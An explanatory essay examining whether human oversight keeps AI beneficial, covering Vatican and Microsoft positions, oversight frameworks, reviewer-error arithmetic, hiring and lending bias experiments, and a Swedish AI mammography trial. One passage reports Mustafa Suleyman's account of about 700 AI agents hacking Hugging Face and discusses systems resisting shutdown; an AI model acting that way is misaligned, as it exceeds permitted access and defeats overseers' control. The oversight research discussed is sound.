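# Whether human oversight is enough to keep AI use beneficial, and what would make it reliable

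## What it means to say that people decide whether AI does good

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that an organisation assigns people to watch an AI system and step in when its output or use would do harm. For example, a radiologist might check a program's reading of a head scan, and an engineer might follow the program's results over months and withdraw it if they get worse. Companies, legislators and religious leaders have put human oversight near the centre of their plans for AI, and European law requires it for systems in areas such as hiring, policing and health care. The usual reasoning is that AI is a tool and a tool does what people make it do, so the way to keep AI beneficial is to keep a person in charge.

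The idea that people decide whether AI does good combines three separate claims. The first is that people, never machines, are morally responsible for what AI does. The second is that whether AI helps or harms depends on the choices of the people who use it. The third is that having a person check the AI is a sufficient safeguard. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. For example, a factory owner may be to blame for a boiler explosion that no operator could have prevented, and having an inspector check the boiler without a pressure gauge would not prevent another explosion.

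### Responsibility, use and checking

Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, an address to AI scientists at the Vatican, argued that responsibility stays with people because machines have no experiences and do not know from within what responsibility is, so they cannot answer for a harm. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, as some people now propose, would risk hiding the humans behind the system and would leave victims "to confront a faceless entity", in the English version carried by Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. The practical side of this argument is strong, since a court can fine a company or imprison a person, but a program has nothing to lose.

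Microsoft takes the same side in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a set of rules for its own AI models that it published on 14 September 2026. The company states that its models are not conscious and rejects legal personhood for them, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Its competitor Anthropic calls itself "deeply uncertain" whether its model Claude could have moral status. The two companies differ more about consciousness than about responsibility. Moral status concerns what others owe a being, while responsibility concerns what that being must answer for. An infant, for example, has moral status but no responsibility. Anthropic's uncertainty about moral status therefore doesn't undermine the claim about responsibility.

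The best support for the claim that outcomes depend on users is that the same ability can serve opposite ends. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft rules allow its models to help authorised defenders find software vulnerabilities and write test programs that exploit them, but not to assist offensive cyberoperations. Much of the technical work is the same in both cases. The difference is who is asking and with whose permission, which a distant company often cannot see. Microsoft therefore lets operators (the businesses that run its models) and individual users adjust how a model behaves, within limits that neither can remove. Leo XIV also said that the future of AI depends on human choices, including the choice to refuse some applications altogether, though he counts many more people than the users among those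 who choose.

Hardly anyone states outright that a human check is enough, but organisations imply it when they answer a worry about an AI system by pointing to the employee who approves its output. In this arrangement, which engineers call a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a person has approved it. There is a serious case for it. The reviewer may know relevant facts that are missing from the system's data, and may make different mistakes from the machine. Someone who objects to the decision also has a person to talk to. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people in many fields increasingly regard human oversight as a critical, perhaps final, safeguard, though they add that it cannot address every risk.

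Microsoft's draft goes a long way towards making such intervention possible. Its models must accept interruption, correction and shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than break a rule to finish it, as Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, explained the urgency by saying that in July about 700 AI agents from OpenAI, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, had hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Reviewers cannot protect anybody from a system that resists shutdown, but even when a system accepts correction, someone must notice that it has gone wrong, and a rule about the model's behaviour does not ensure that anyone will. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the draft, and expects a revised version to guide development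 from 2027.

Leo XIV also asked for more than a human check. He said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective, informed and responsible human control, and he urged states to take concrete steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He then named what may be the most urgent gap, the lack of institutions that provide independent supervision and ways to examine a decision, contest it and repair the harm.

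### Is technology neutral?

The claim that people decide whether AI does good resembles an older idea in the philosophy of technology, the neutrality thesis, which holds that a tool has no moral character of its own. A knife can cut bread or a throat, and whether it does good or evil depends on the person using it. The thesis explains how one object can have opposite effects, and it places blame on beings that have intentions. It also gives a good reason not to ban a helpful thing because a few people misuse it. As a guide to policy, it suggests that lawmakers should regulate how people use tools, not how tools are designed.

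In *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* (2023), the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that designers make every technology for some people and uses rather than others, and build in features that make certain actions easy and others awkward. He calls technologies "double-charged" because each has a pull towards good and a pull towards evil, which may differ in strength. A bayonet and a Swiss Army knife can both wound, but only the bayonet is designed for it. He concludes that "the design of any technology is a moral act". In his view, companies that release chatbots or driverless cars to see what happens, and rely on the small print if it goes badly, are trying to shift their own responsibility onto users.

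A defender of neutrality can answer that even a slanted tool needs a user, and that people have killed with kitchen knives. Floridi can grant this, since a technology with a double charge, pulling toward both good and evil, still leaves room for the user's choice. But on his argument, it doesn't follow that designers have no responsibility. He also remarks that the people who defend the neutrality thesis are those who decided which values to build in, and that they usually prefer not to have those values examined. This is a point about motives and doesn't affect whether the thesis is true. His belief that digital technology pulls much more strongly toward good is a factual claim, and it could be true of one system and false of another.

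Design choices matter more in AI than in knives because they are harder for the user to see. Leo XIV spoke of people whose names end up on a list of suspects or in a border-control database. The officer at the border sees a flag on a screen, but somebody else chose which data to collect, which patterns count as suspicious and how many innocent travellers to flag for each guilty one. A conscientious officer who uses the system as intended may still detain the wrong people.

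The pope had made the same argument in general terms in *Magnifica humanitas*, his May 2026 letter to the Church on AI. In a passage included in Ascension Press' *5 Key Paragraphs from Pope Leo XIV’s Magnifica Humanitas*, he writes that every technical tool embodies choices through what it measures, ignores and optimises, and that a system that shuts people out with no possibility of appeal is more than a tool "to be used well". In another passage, reprinted in The Tablet's *‘The human person risks being reduced to a cog in a machine’*, he holds that technology takes on the character of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it. Leo XIV can therefore call AI a tool and deny that it is neutral without contradiction. AI cannot take the blame because it is a tool, but its designers and investors can share the blame with its users because their choices shaped it.

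### What human oversight consists of

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It requires one or more people to monitor the system and to intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Under this definition, a bystander who happens to spot a mistake is not providing oversight, because nobody gave that person the job. Having a reviewer also doesn't show that oversight works until somebody has looked at the results.

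The framework divides oversight into at least three layers, which Gaube and colleagues illustrate with a program that looks for bleeding in head scans. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects the program's report on one patient. Rejecting or changing what the AI proposed is called an override. Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many cases, as when a developer notices that accuracy has drifted and retrains the program, or a hospital limits its use to certain patients. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to demand retraining. The layers depend on one another. A radiologist who keeps overriding the same kind of mistake can do little about its cause except report it to someone who can fix it.

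Those people often work for different organisations. In European law, the provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. Here the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The distinction matters because a reviewer needs four things, and neither organisation can supply all of them.

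The reviewer needs the scan itself as well as the program's result, some measure of how certain that result is, and warnings about the kinds of patient for whom the program performs badly. Much of this information can come only from the provider. The reviewer also needs medical skill and an understanding of how this particular program tends to fail. The reviewer needs time, and Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to stop or change the result. Where that authority is missing, they warn of an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

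Even with all four, oversight has limits. People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for long stretches. Explaining an AI system's output does not guarantee that the reviewer understands it. Adding reviewers may not help either. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example and found a risk that two appointed overseers would each leave the matter to the other. When many AI agents act together, checking them in real time may not be feasible.

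Having a human involved can reassure people whether or not it protects them. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, cites a growing body of studies in which people feel more comfortable with an AI system when a human takes part. If a doctor approves an AI's diagnoses without changing any, patients may trust the diagnoses more even though they are no better.

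### When a review removes more errors than it adds

A human reviewer can make an AI system's results worse as well as better. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 500 errors. A reviewer checks every decision and corrects 60% of the errors, leaving 200. But the reviewer also wrongly overrides 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which creates 285 new errors. The total is now 485, only 15 fewer than with no reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly overrides 4% instead, that creates 380 new errors and the total rises to 580, which is 80 more than with no reviewer, even though the reviewer corrected most of the system's mistakes.

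Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f. Review therefore reduces errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

that is, only if the error rate times the catch rate exceeds the share of correct outputs times the false-override rate. (An override counts as a catch here only if it puts the right answer in place of the wrong one. In a yes-or-no decision that happens automatically; where there are many possible answers, a reviewer may swap one mistake for another.) As the AI improves, there is less for the reviewer to catch and more to spoil. For a reviewer who always catches 60% of errors, the break-even point moves like this:

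| AI's error rate | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors the reviewer catches | False-override rate above which review adds errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 15.0% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 0.6% |

The In-Mind article describes an imaginary program, DocBot, that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while human doctors diagnose 80% correctly. Suppose a doctor reviews DocBot's yes-or-no diagnoses of 1,000 patients and overrides it at every disagreement, and that the two err independently. The doctor corrects 80 of DocBot's 100 errors but spoils 180 of its 900 correct answers. That leaves 200 errors, the same number the doctor would have made without DocBot, because the doctor's answer is always the one used. To improve on DocBot, doctors must override it only when they have good reason to think they know better.

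In practice, human reviewers accept some wrong AI outputs and reject some sound ones. They accept wrong outputs partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even against other evidence. In-Mind concludes that people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone, and that human involvement tends to lower accuracy when the AI is the more accurate of the two.

Whether a review does good depends on how much harm each error does as well as on the number of errors. A missed brain bleed may kill the patient, while a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary procedure. In the example with 4% wrong overrides, the reviewer removes 300 errors and adds 380. The review is still worth having if the errors it removes would have done, on average, more than about 1.27 times as much harm as the errors it adds. A review can also increase the total harm while reducing the number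 of errors.

The systemic layer deserves attention because one repair there can remove more errors than reviewing every decision. If an engineer traces a fifth of the 500 errors to one faulty data source and repairs it, 100 errors disappear, and every correct output stays as it was provided the repair breaks nothing else. By comparison, the reviewer who checked all 10,000 decisions achieved a net gain of 15, even at the better of the two override rates.

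### Reliable control and good purposes

This arithmetic is the same whatever the decisions are for. Suppose a government uses an AI system to pick out its critics for arrest and appoints reviewers who have full information, long training, plenty of time and the power to cancel any arrest. They free everyone the system mistook for a critic and let no real critic go. Judged by the government's task, their oversight is perfect, but it still serves the government that appointed them.

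Gaube and colleagues partly guard against this, since they measure oversight by harm and list fundamental rights among the things to protect. Somebody must still decide which harms count, and in most workplaces that is the reviewer's employer. Microsoft's draft deals with this by ranking the code first, then the operator's policies, then the user's wishes. No operator or user can unlock help with persecution or with mass surveillance of civilians. This limits bad purposes, but it also means that "human control" of these models is primarily control by Microsoft. In *Magnifica humanitas* Leo XIV observes that private companies, often with more resources than many governments, now drive innovation, and that this makes it harder to direct technology towards the common good.

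People also disagree about what the common good is. The pope thinks the decisive question about AI is what it should serve, and his answer gives special weight to those in greatest need. Others would maximise the total benefit, or leave each person to pursue their own ends. Even a hospital that wants only to help its patients may have to choose between the scanning program that misses the fewest bleeds overall and one that misses them at equal rates in every group of patients. Floridi allows that several such trade-offs may be equally good, and asks designers to make the choice openly so that others can dispute it. Microsoft has asked the public whether an idea like "human flourishing" is concrete enough to evaluate. When people cannot agree on the goal, much depends on who may object and whether anyone has to listen, which are matters for law and institutions. The pope writes on this point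 that "it is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract", in a letter quoted in Religion News Service's *Pope Leo applies Catholic social teaching to artificial intelligence*.

In each of the ten cases below, somebody could plausibly claim that people were in charge. Some of those people checked single outputs, such as a loan recommendation or a breast scan. Others ran a welfare agency, planned a military strike, approved the actions of AI agents, drafted a law or wrote the rules for a company's customers. The later cases cover a company that set few limits, users who ignore every rule and developers who judge their own promises. For each case, the public record gives at least a partial answer to four questions: who made the choice, what they could see, what they could stop, and who could hold them to account. The cases are not a random sample, because failures attract journalists and investigators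 while a reviewer who does the job well seldom makes the news. They therefore cannot be used to estimate how often oversight works. The experiments and the medical trial correct for this a little, since their researchers set out to take measurements without waiting for something to go wrong.

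## Staff checking AI advice on hiring and lending

Employers and banks use AI to rank people who apply for jobs and loans, and an employee usually makes the final decision. That employee is supposed to notice when the AI favours applicants because of their gender or nationality. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Germany and Italy would do this. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) report that the staff followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, and some bias reached the final decisions in both cases.

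### The European Commission's experiment

The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023 they recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries and gave them two tasks. In the first, people added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the second, each person borrowed 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to send back to the lender. The researchers treated people who solved many sums as good employees and people who repaid a lot as good borrowers. The average applicant solved 61 sums and paid back 108 points.

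The team then trained AI models on these results. The fair models predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The discriminatory models, which the researchers call "generic", also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the team's conference paper on the experiment, reports that the fair models were less accurate, at 84.5% compared with just over 91% for the discriminatory ones.

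In the summer of 2023, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 from the discriminatory one. The AI graded every applicant on a five-step scale, and the professionals could ignore the grades. They earned money based on how well an applicant they had chosen performed, an average of about €6 in hiring and €4.40 in lending. The researchers told those with the discriminatory AI that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

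Few of them relied on either AI much. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher than the other's, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and tossing a coin would give 50%. The rate was the same for the fair AI and the discriminatory one. As a result, advice did not improve their choices:

| Group | Average result of the applicants they chose | Average result of the applicants the AI recommended |
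|---|---|---|
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 points repaid | |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Lending, discriminatory AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 sums | |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Hiring, discriminatory AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |

The professionals did no better than they would have by picking applicants at random. The table may overstate the AI's performance, though, because the models graded the same applicants whose results the team had used to train them. In the table, borrowers recommended by the discriminatory AI repaid about five points more than those recommended by the fair AI, so a lender trying to maximize earnings had a reason to accept the discrimination.

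Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise equal man about 54% of the time, although 51% of them had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. The fair AI removed this gap. With the discriminatory AI, male professionals went from favouring women to favouring men, while the effect on female professionals was weaker. The conference paper describes this reversal as general, but the full report describes an overall reduction in gender bias.

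Nationality bias was harder to remove. Professionals working alone were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country. The fair AI did not change German professionals' bias against Italians. The discriminatory AI made Italian applicants less likely to succeed, with the largest effect among Italian professionals, who had not been biased against their compatriots before seeing its advice.

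Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign that people used the fair AI as a neutral starting point and then discriminated more precisely, which had been a worry before the experiment. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with either AI and without one, so the fair AI didn't stop people from acting on those preferences.

### Why the professionals overrode the AI, or didn't

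The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals for an hour each, and seven people then took part in group workshops. Thirteen volunteers can explain some of the choices, but they cannot show how common a view is among bank or personnel staff.

Those who would override the AI mostly said they could judge an individual case better than it could. They trusted it to organise data but were reluctant to let it rate an interview. A loan officer said staff could depart from a recommendation if they had spoken to the customer and could justify their own view of the customer's credit. Others wanted a CV, or details about the applicant's family and housing, before deciding. Several also wanted to know how past recommendations had turned out, because nobody had told them whether the AI was usually right.

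The reasons for going along with a biased recommendation had more to do with the employer. Most interviewees did not know whether their company had an organised way of preventing discrimination by AI. When their doubts conflicted with company instructions, they put the instructions first. One finance professional asked whose perspective the AI should take and remarked, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." A reviewer who thinks this way may notice bias and have the authority to correct it, but see no reason to do so.

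People's reports of how much they rely on AI are also unreliable. In the main experiment, professionals who reported relying on the AI did not follow it more often than the others. Those given the discriminatory AI rated it as highly for fairness as the others rated the fair AI, even though the researchers had explained the difference.

### The Washington hiring experiment

Other reviewers have followed AI advice much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for interviews. The participants came from an online research platform and each received $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work.

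In each round a participant had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Four had résumés of similar quality. Two of those four were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, which participants could tell from names and membership of student and community groups. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. The 16 jobs ranged from nurse practitioner to cinema or theatre usher. Some of the simulated AI recommendations were neutral, some favoured one group at rates the team had measured in real language models, and some favoured one group every time.

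After exclusions, the team analysed 1,526 rounds and measured how often a participant chose more white candidates than others. For well-paid jobs, this happened 49% of the time, both with no advice and with neutral advice. It rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. With moderate bias, people matched the AI almost exactly. When it favoured white candidates 74% of the time, they did so 75% of the time. Previous hiring experience made no measurable difference. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI consistently recommended the others.

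The European 55% and the American 90% measure different things. The European figure is how often people chose the higher-graded of two applicants, while the American one describes the racial majority among three picks. The set-ups also differed in ways that probably matter. The Washington résumés were about equally good, so participants had little reason to resist the advice, whereas the European applicants differed in education, income and other things the professionals cared about. The European participants also knew which AI they had, while the Americans did not know that theirs was biased. Neither team tested which of these differences explains the gap.

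### People with AI against the better of the two

These two experiments measured discrimination. A larger body of research compares the performance of people using AI with the better of two alternatives, the person alone or the AI alone. The standard reference, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely results are spread. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alternatives (g = −0.23). For tasks where people chose from fixed options, as in hiring and lending, g for the second comparison was −0.27.

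Combining people with AI produced a gain (0.46) when the people were better than the AI to begin with, and a loss (−0.54) when the AI was better. One of the pooled studies found both effects. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers are least reliable in the jobs where the AI outperforms them, which are also the jobs where it makes few errors for them to catch.

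The result describes the AI of those years, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when it was limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. In October 2026, the same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text and makes images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself. Its margin of error (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps with that of the earlier estimate, so it doesn't show that the problem has grown. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, it probably lags behind the newest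 models.

Results vary widely around these averages, and a loss of performance is not necessarily a failure of oversight. A bank may reasonably accept a few more errors if a person can explain the decision to the applicant. But the 2024 figures support In-Mind's conclusion that adding a person tends to lower accuracy when the AI performs better than the person.

### Why reviewers miss bias

Discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, but a reviewer sees one decision at a time. In the Washington experiment, the extreme AI recommended both white candidates and neither of the other two qualified candidates. An impartial AI picking two of the four at random would do the same one time in six, so one round is weak evidence of bias. Four such rounds in a row would happen by chance about once in 1,300 times, but a reviewer would have to keep count to notice the pattern.

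Detecting smaller biases takes far more cases. The European professionals favoured women by 54% to 46%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a preference that small, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 1,200 choices between a man and a woman. Each professional made only 12 choices in total, too few to detect such a preference in themselves or in the AI, however carefully they reviewed. The researchers could detect it because they had 5,520 choices from the group without AI.

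The advice also changes how reviewers look at a case. A reviewer who sees a grade before the application may treat it as a starting point and look for reasons to agree with it, which psychologists call anchoring. In the European experiment, an applicant's grade affected the professionals' choices even after the researchers accounted for all the other visible information about the applicant. At its extreme, anchoring becomes automation bias, which is hard to prove in a particular case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where people disagree about what a fair outcome would have been, so there is often no correct answer to compare the reviewer's decision with.

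Finally, overrides let reviewers act on their own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that their professionals showed less automation bias than algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. When the fair AI recommended an applicant who did not match a professional's preferences, the professional could choose the other one. An employer who counts overrides as proof of independent judgment would count these too. The answers to the four questions in this case are that the professionals made the choice, could see the AI's criteria and could reject any recommendation, but nobody asked them to explain a rejection.

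### The remedies researchers have tried

Explanations are the most popular remedy, and the evidence for them is mixed. The 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, but this is a correlation across experiments, and the gain is relative to people working alone. The European professionals saw how each characteristic had affected the grade and still said they lacked reasons. The display also misled some of them into thinking that the AI assessed each characteristic separately, when it could combine them. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine describes another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice.

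The evidence that bias training helps is promising but weak. Some Washington participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test, which some employers use in training, measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reported that "bias dropped 13%" as a result. Wilson and colleagues actually found a 13% rise in selections of candidates who did not fit the stereotype, such as Black candidates for well-paid jobs. The effect of task order differed significantly by type of job, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was significant. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices, and the team suggests that any reminder about stereotypes might work as well.

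Telling reviewers that the AI was biased did not prevent discrimination in the European experiment. Everyone who used the discriminatory AI received this warning, so the experiment could not measure its effect. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people choosing between German and Turkish candidates relied less on the AI once they noticed its bias. Reviewers may therefore be influenced more by noticing bias themselves than by being told about it.

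Another proposal is to have reviewers decide before they see the advice, which should weaken anchoring. Neither hiring experiment tested this properly, but both included a similar step. Every Washington participant made a first selection without AI, then followed the biased advice on later jobs. The European professionals wrote down which characteristics they valued before they began, but this did not protect Italian applicants. Deciding first also has a drawback if reviewers then keep their own answer whenever it differs from the advice, as the doctor reviewing DocBot did.

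An employer can measure reviewers' attention by planting known mistakes in their work and seeing who catches them. The unqualified candidate in the Washington experiment served this purpose. The AI never recommended that candidate, yet participants chose them in 345 of 2,300 rounds, or 15%. The researchers discarded those rounds, and participants in the remaining ones still followed the biased AI. So catching an obvious mistake doesn't show that a reviewer will catch discrimination. A better test, which neither team tried, would be to send the same reviewer two applications, weeks apart, that differ only in the applicant's gender or race.

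The best-supported remedy so far is to change what the reviewer does. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task did better, both against people alone (p = 0.005) and against the better of people or AI alone (p = 0.031). This is also a correlation, and in 2024 only three experiments had tried a fixed division, and their gain was not statistically significant. In hiring, the AI might check qualifications while the recruiter judges the interview, which is close to what the European professionals said they wanted.

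Gaudeul and colleagues recommend checks on the reviewers: written guidance on when to override, a recorded reason for each override, and regular audits of the final decisions for bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's own summary, also recommends showing staff data on their performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test these proposals, but they address the problem of scale, since an auditor looking at thousands of decisions can find a bias that no reviewer could see.

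### Whether the results apply to real work

An obvious objection to both experiments is that no real applicant lost a job or a loan. A recruiter who discriminates may face a lawsuit, a loan officer has had training, and both can ask a colleague. The European professionals predicted how many sums a stranger could do, and some complained that income is irrelevant to hiring and that the interview deserved more weight. Experience with a real job may help, since people from online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants in the 2026 analysis. The Parliament Magazine piece also mentions child-welfare staff in Britain who corrected an algorithm's mistakes.

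Other differences suggest that real work could be worse. The Washington team chose four minutes per round because recruiters spend about a minute on a résumé. The European participants were working professionals, 44% with more than five years' experience, and they still did no better than chance. Feedback is often poor in real jobs too. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but it never finds out whether the people it turned down would have, and an employer may wait years to discover whether a hire was good. Employees also have a boss to please, and those interviewed said they would follow company instructions.

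The experiments therefore show that human review can let bias through, and some of the ways this happens, but they cannot show how often it happens in actual personnel departments and banks. Better evidence is hard to get. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the Washington study, told HCAMag that privacy makes access to real hiring data "almost impossible". The Parliament Magazine piece, written before the European Union adopted its AI law, proposes making such evidence a condition of approval. Companies would have to run randomised trials of each high-risk system with its human reviewers, and could not introduce the system in its existing form if the reviewers failed to prevent its biases.

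## Radiologists reading breast scans with AI

In a working breast cancer screening programme, Swedish researchers ran a randomised trial of an AI system together with the people who check it. The trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), enrolled more than 100,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Radiologists who used AI found more cancers than those who did not, raised no more false alarms and did a little over half as much reading. This is some of the strongest evidence that human judgment and AI can work well together. But the AI also reduced human checking, because its score determined whether one radiologist or two read each scan.

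### How the trial worked

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every 18 months to two years. Normally two radiologists read each scan, and the second can see the first one's assessment. They either clear the woman or recall her for more tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's 2023 safety report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the trial changed this process.

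After each woman's mammogram, the hospital's image system randomly assigned her to AI-supported or standard reading. Neither she nor the person taking the images knew which, though the radiologists did. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and scans scoring 10 went to two. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score throughout, but they first looked at the images without the marks. If they were unsure, they could send the scan to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

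The program also flagged the 1% of scans it rated riskiest, and the researchers told radiologists to recall these women unless the flag was an obvious false alarm. It flagged 490 of the first 40,000 women in the AI group. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer, and did not recall the other 301. Recalling all 490 would have increased the group's recalls by about 35%, from 861 to 1,162. Lång and colleagues could not yet know how many of the 301 had a missed cancer, because the two-year follow-up was still under way.

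Radiologists made the final decision on each woman. The researchers planned a check after 80,000 women, and could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The actual rate was 6.1. They also compared the overall recall rate with the clinic's rate before the trial, since a drop might have meant radiologists were missing cancers.

### What the trial found

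The team published its results in three stages. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports the figures from all three, including the 2025 analysis of cancers found among all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results of the two-year follow-up.

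| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Women analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 105,915 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 2.2% | 2.0% | 80,020 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% | 80,020 |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 | 80,020 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 105,915 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% | 105,915 |
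| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% | 105,915 |

The number of cancers found rose by 29%, with a margin of error from 9% to 51%, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Lång and colleagues estimated that the reduction among the first 80,000 women would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work, assuming a rate of 50 scans an hour.

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening. They tend to be more dangerous and show what screening missed. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI-supported reading would count as no worse than reading without AI if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The trial found 12% fewer, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more, so it met its target without proving a reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed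 cancer cases" based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if interval cancers stay the same. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, like the other group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists with AI found 60 cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 without it. None of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

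MASAI also had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it shows that one radiologist with AI can replace two for most scans, but not how much the remaining radiologist adds. The radiologists seem to have prevented many unnecessary recalls by rejecting 301 warnings. As Lång and colleagues point out, leaving the decision to radiologists also avoids unsettled legal questions about AI that reads scans by itself. The trial took place at one reading centre, with one AI program and one type of X-ray machine.

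### The conditions that made it work

The researchers tested the whole arrangement at once, so the trial does not show how much each part contributed. Other evidence suggests that several parts mattered.

The radiologist only had to decide whether to recall a woman, and could check the AI's mark by looking at that part of the image. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped doctors more with detection than with diagnosing a whole illness because a detection can be checked this way, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. In a trial of 50 doctors working through written cases, those who could use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little, and Sánchez presents the explanation as a hypothesis.

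The right answer also became known for most women. A biopsy showed whether a recalled woman had cancer, and follow-up showed which cleared women developed it within two years. Employers and banks don't learn how the people they reject would have done. Even hospitals learn the outcomes only if somebody collects them. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. The doctors using the model, like reviewers in hiring, saw only one case at a time.

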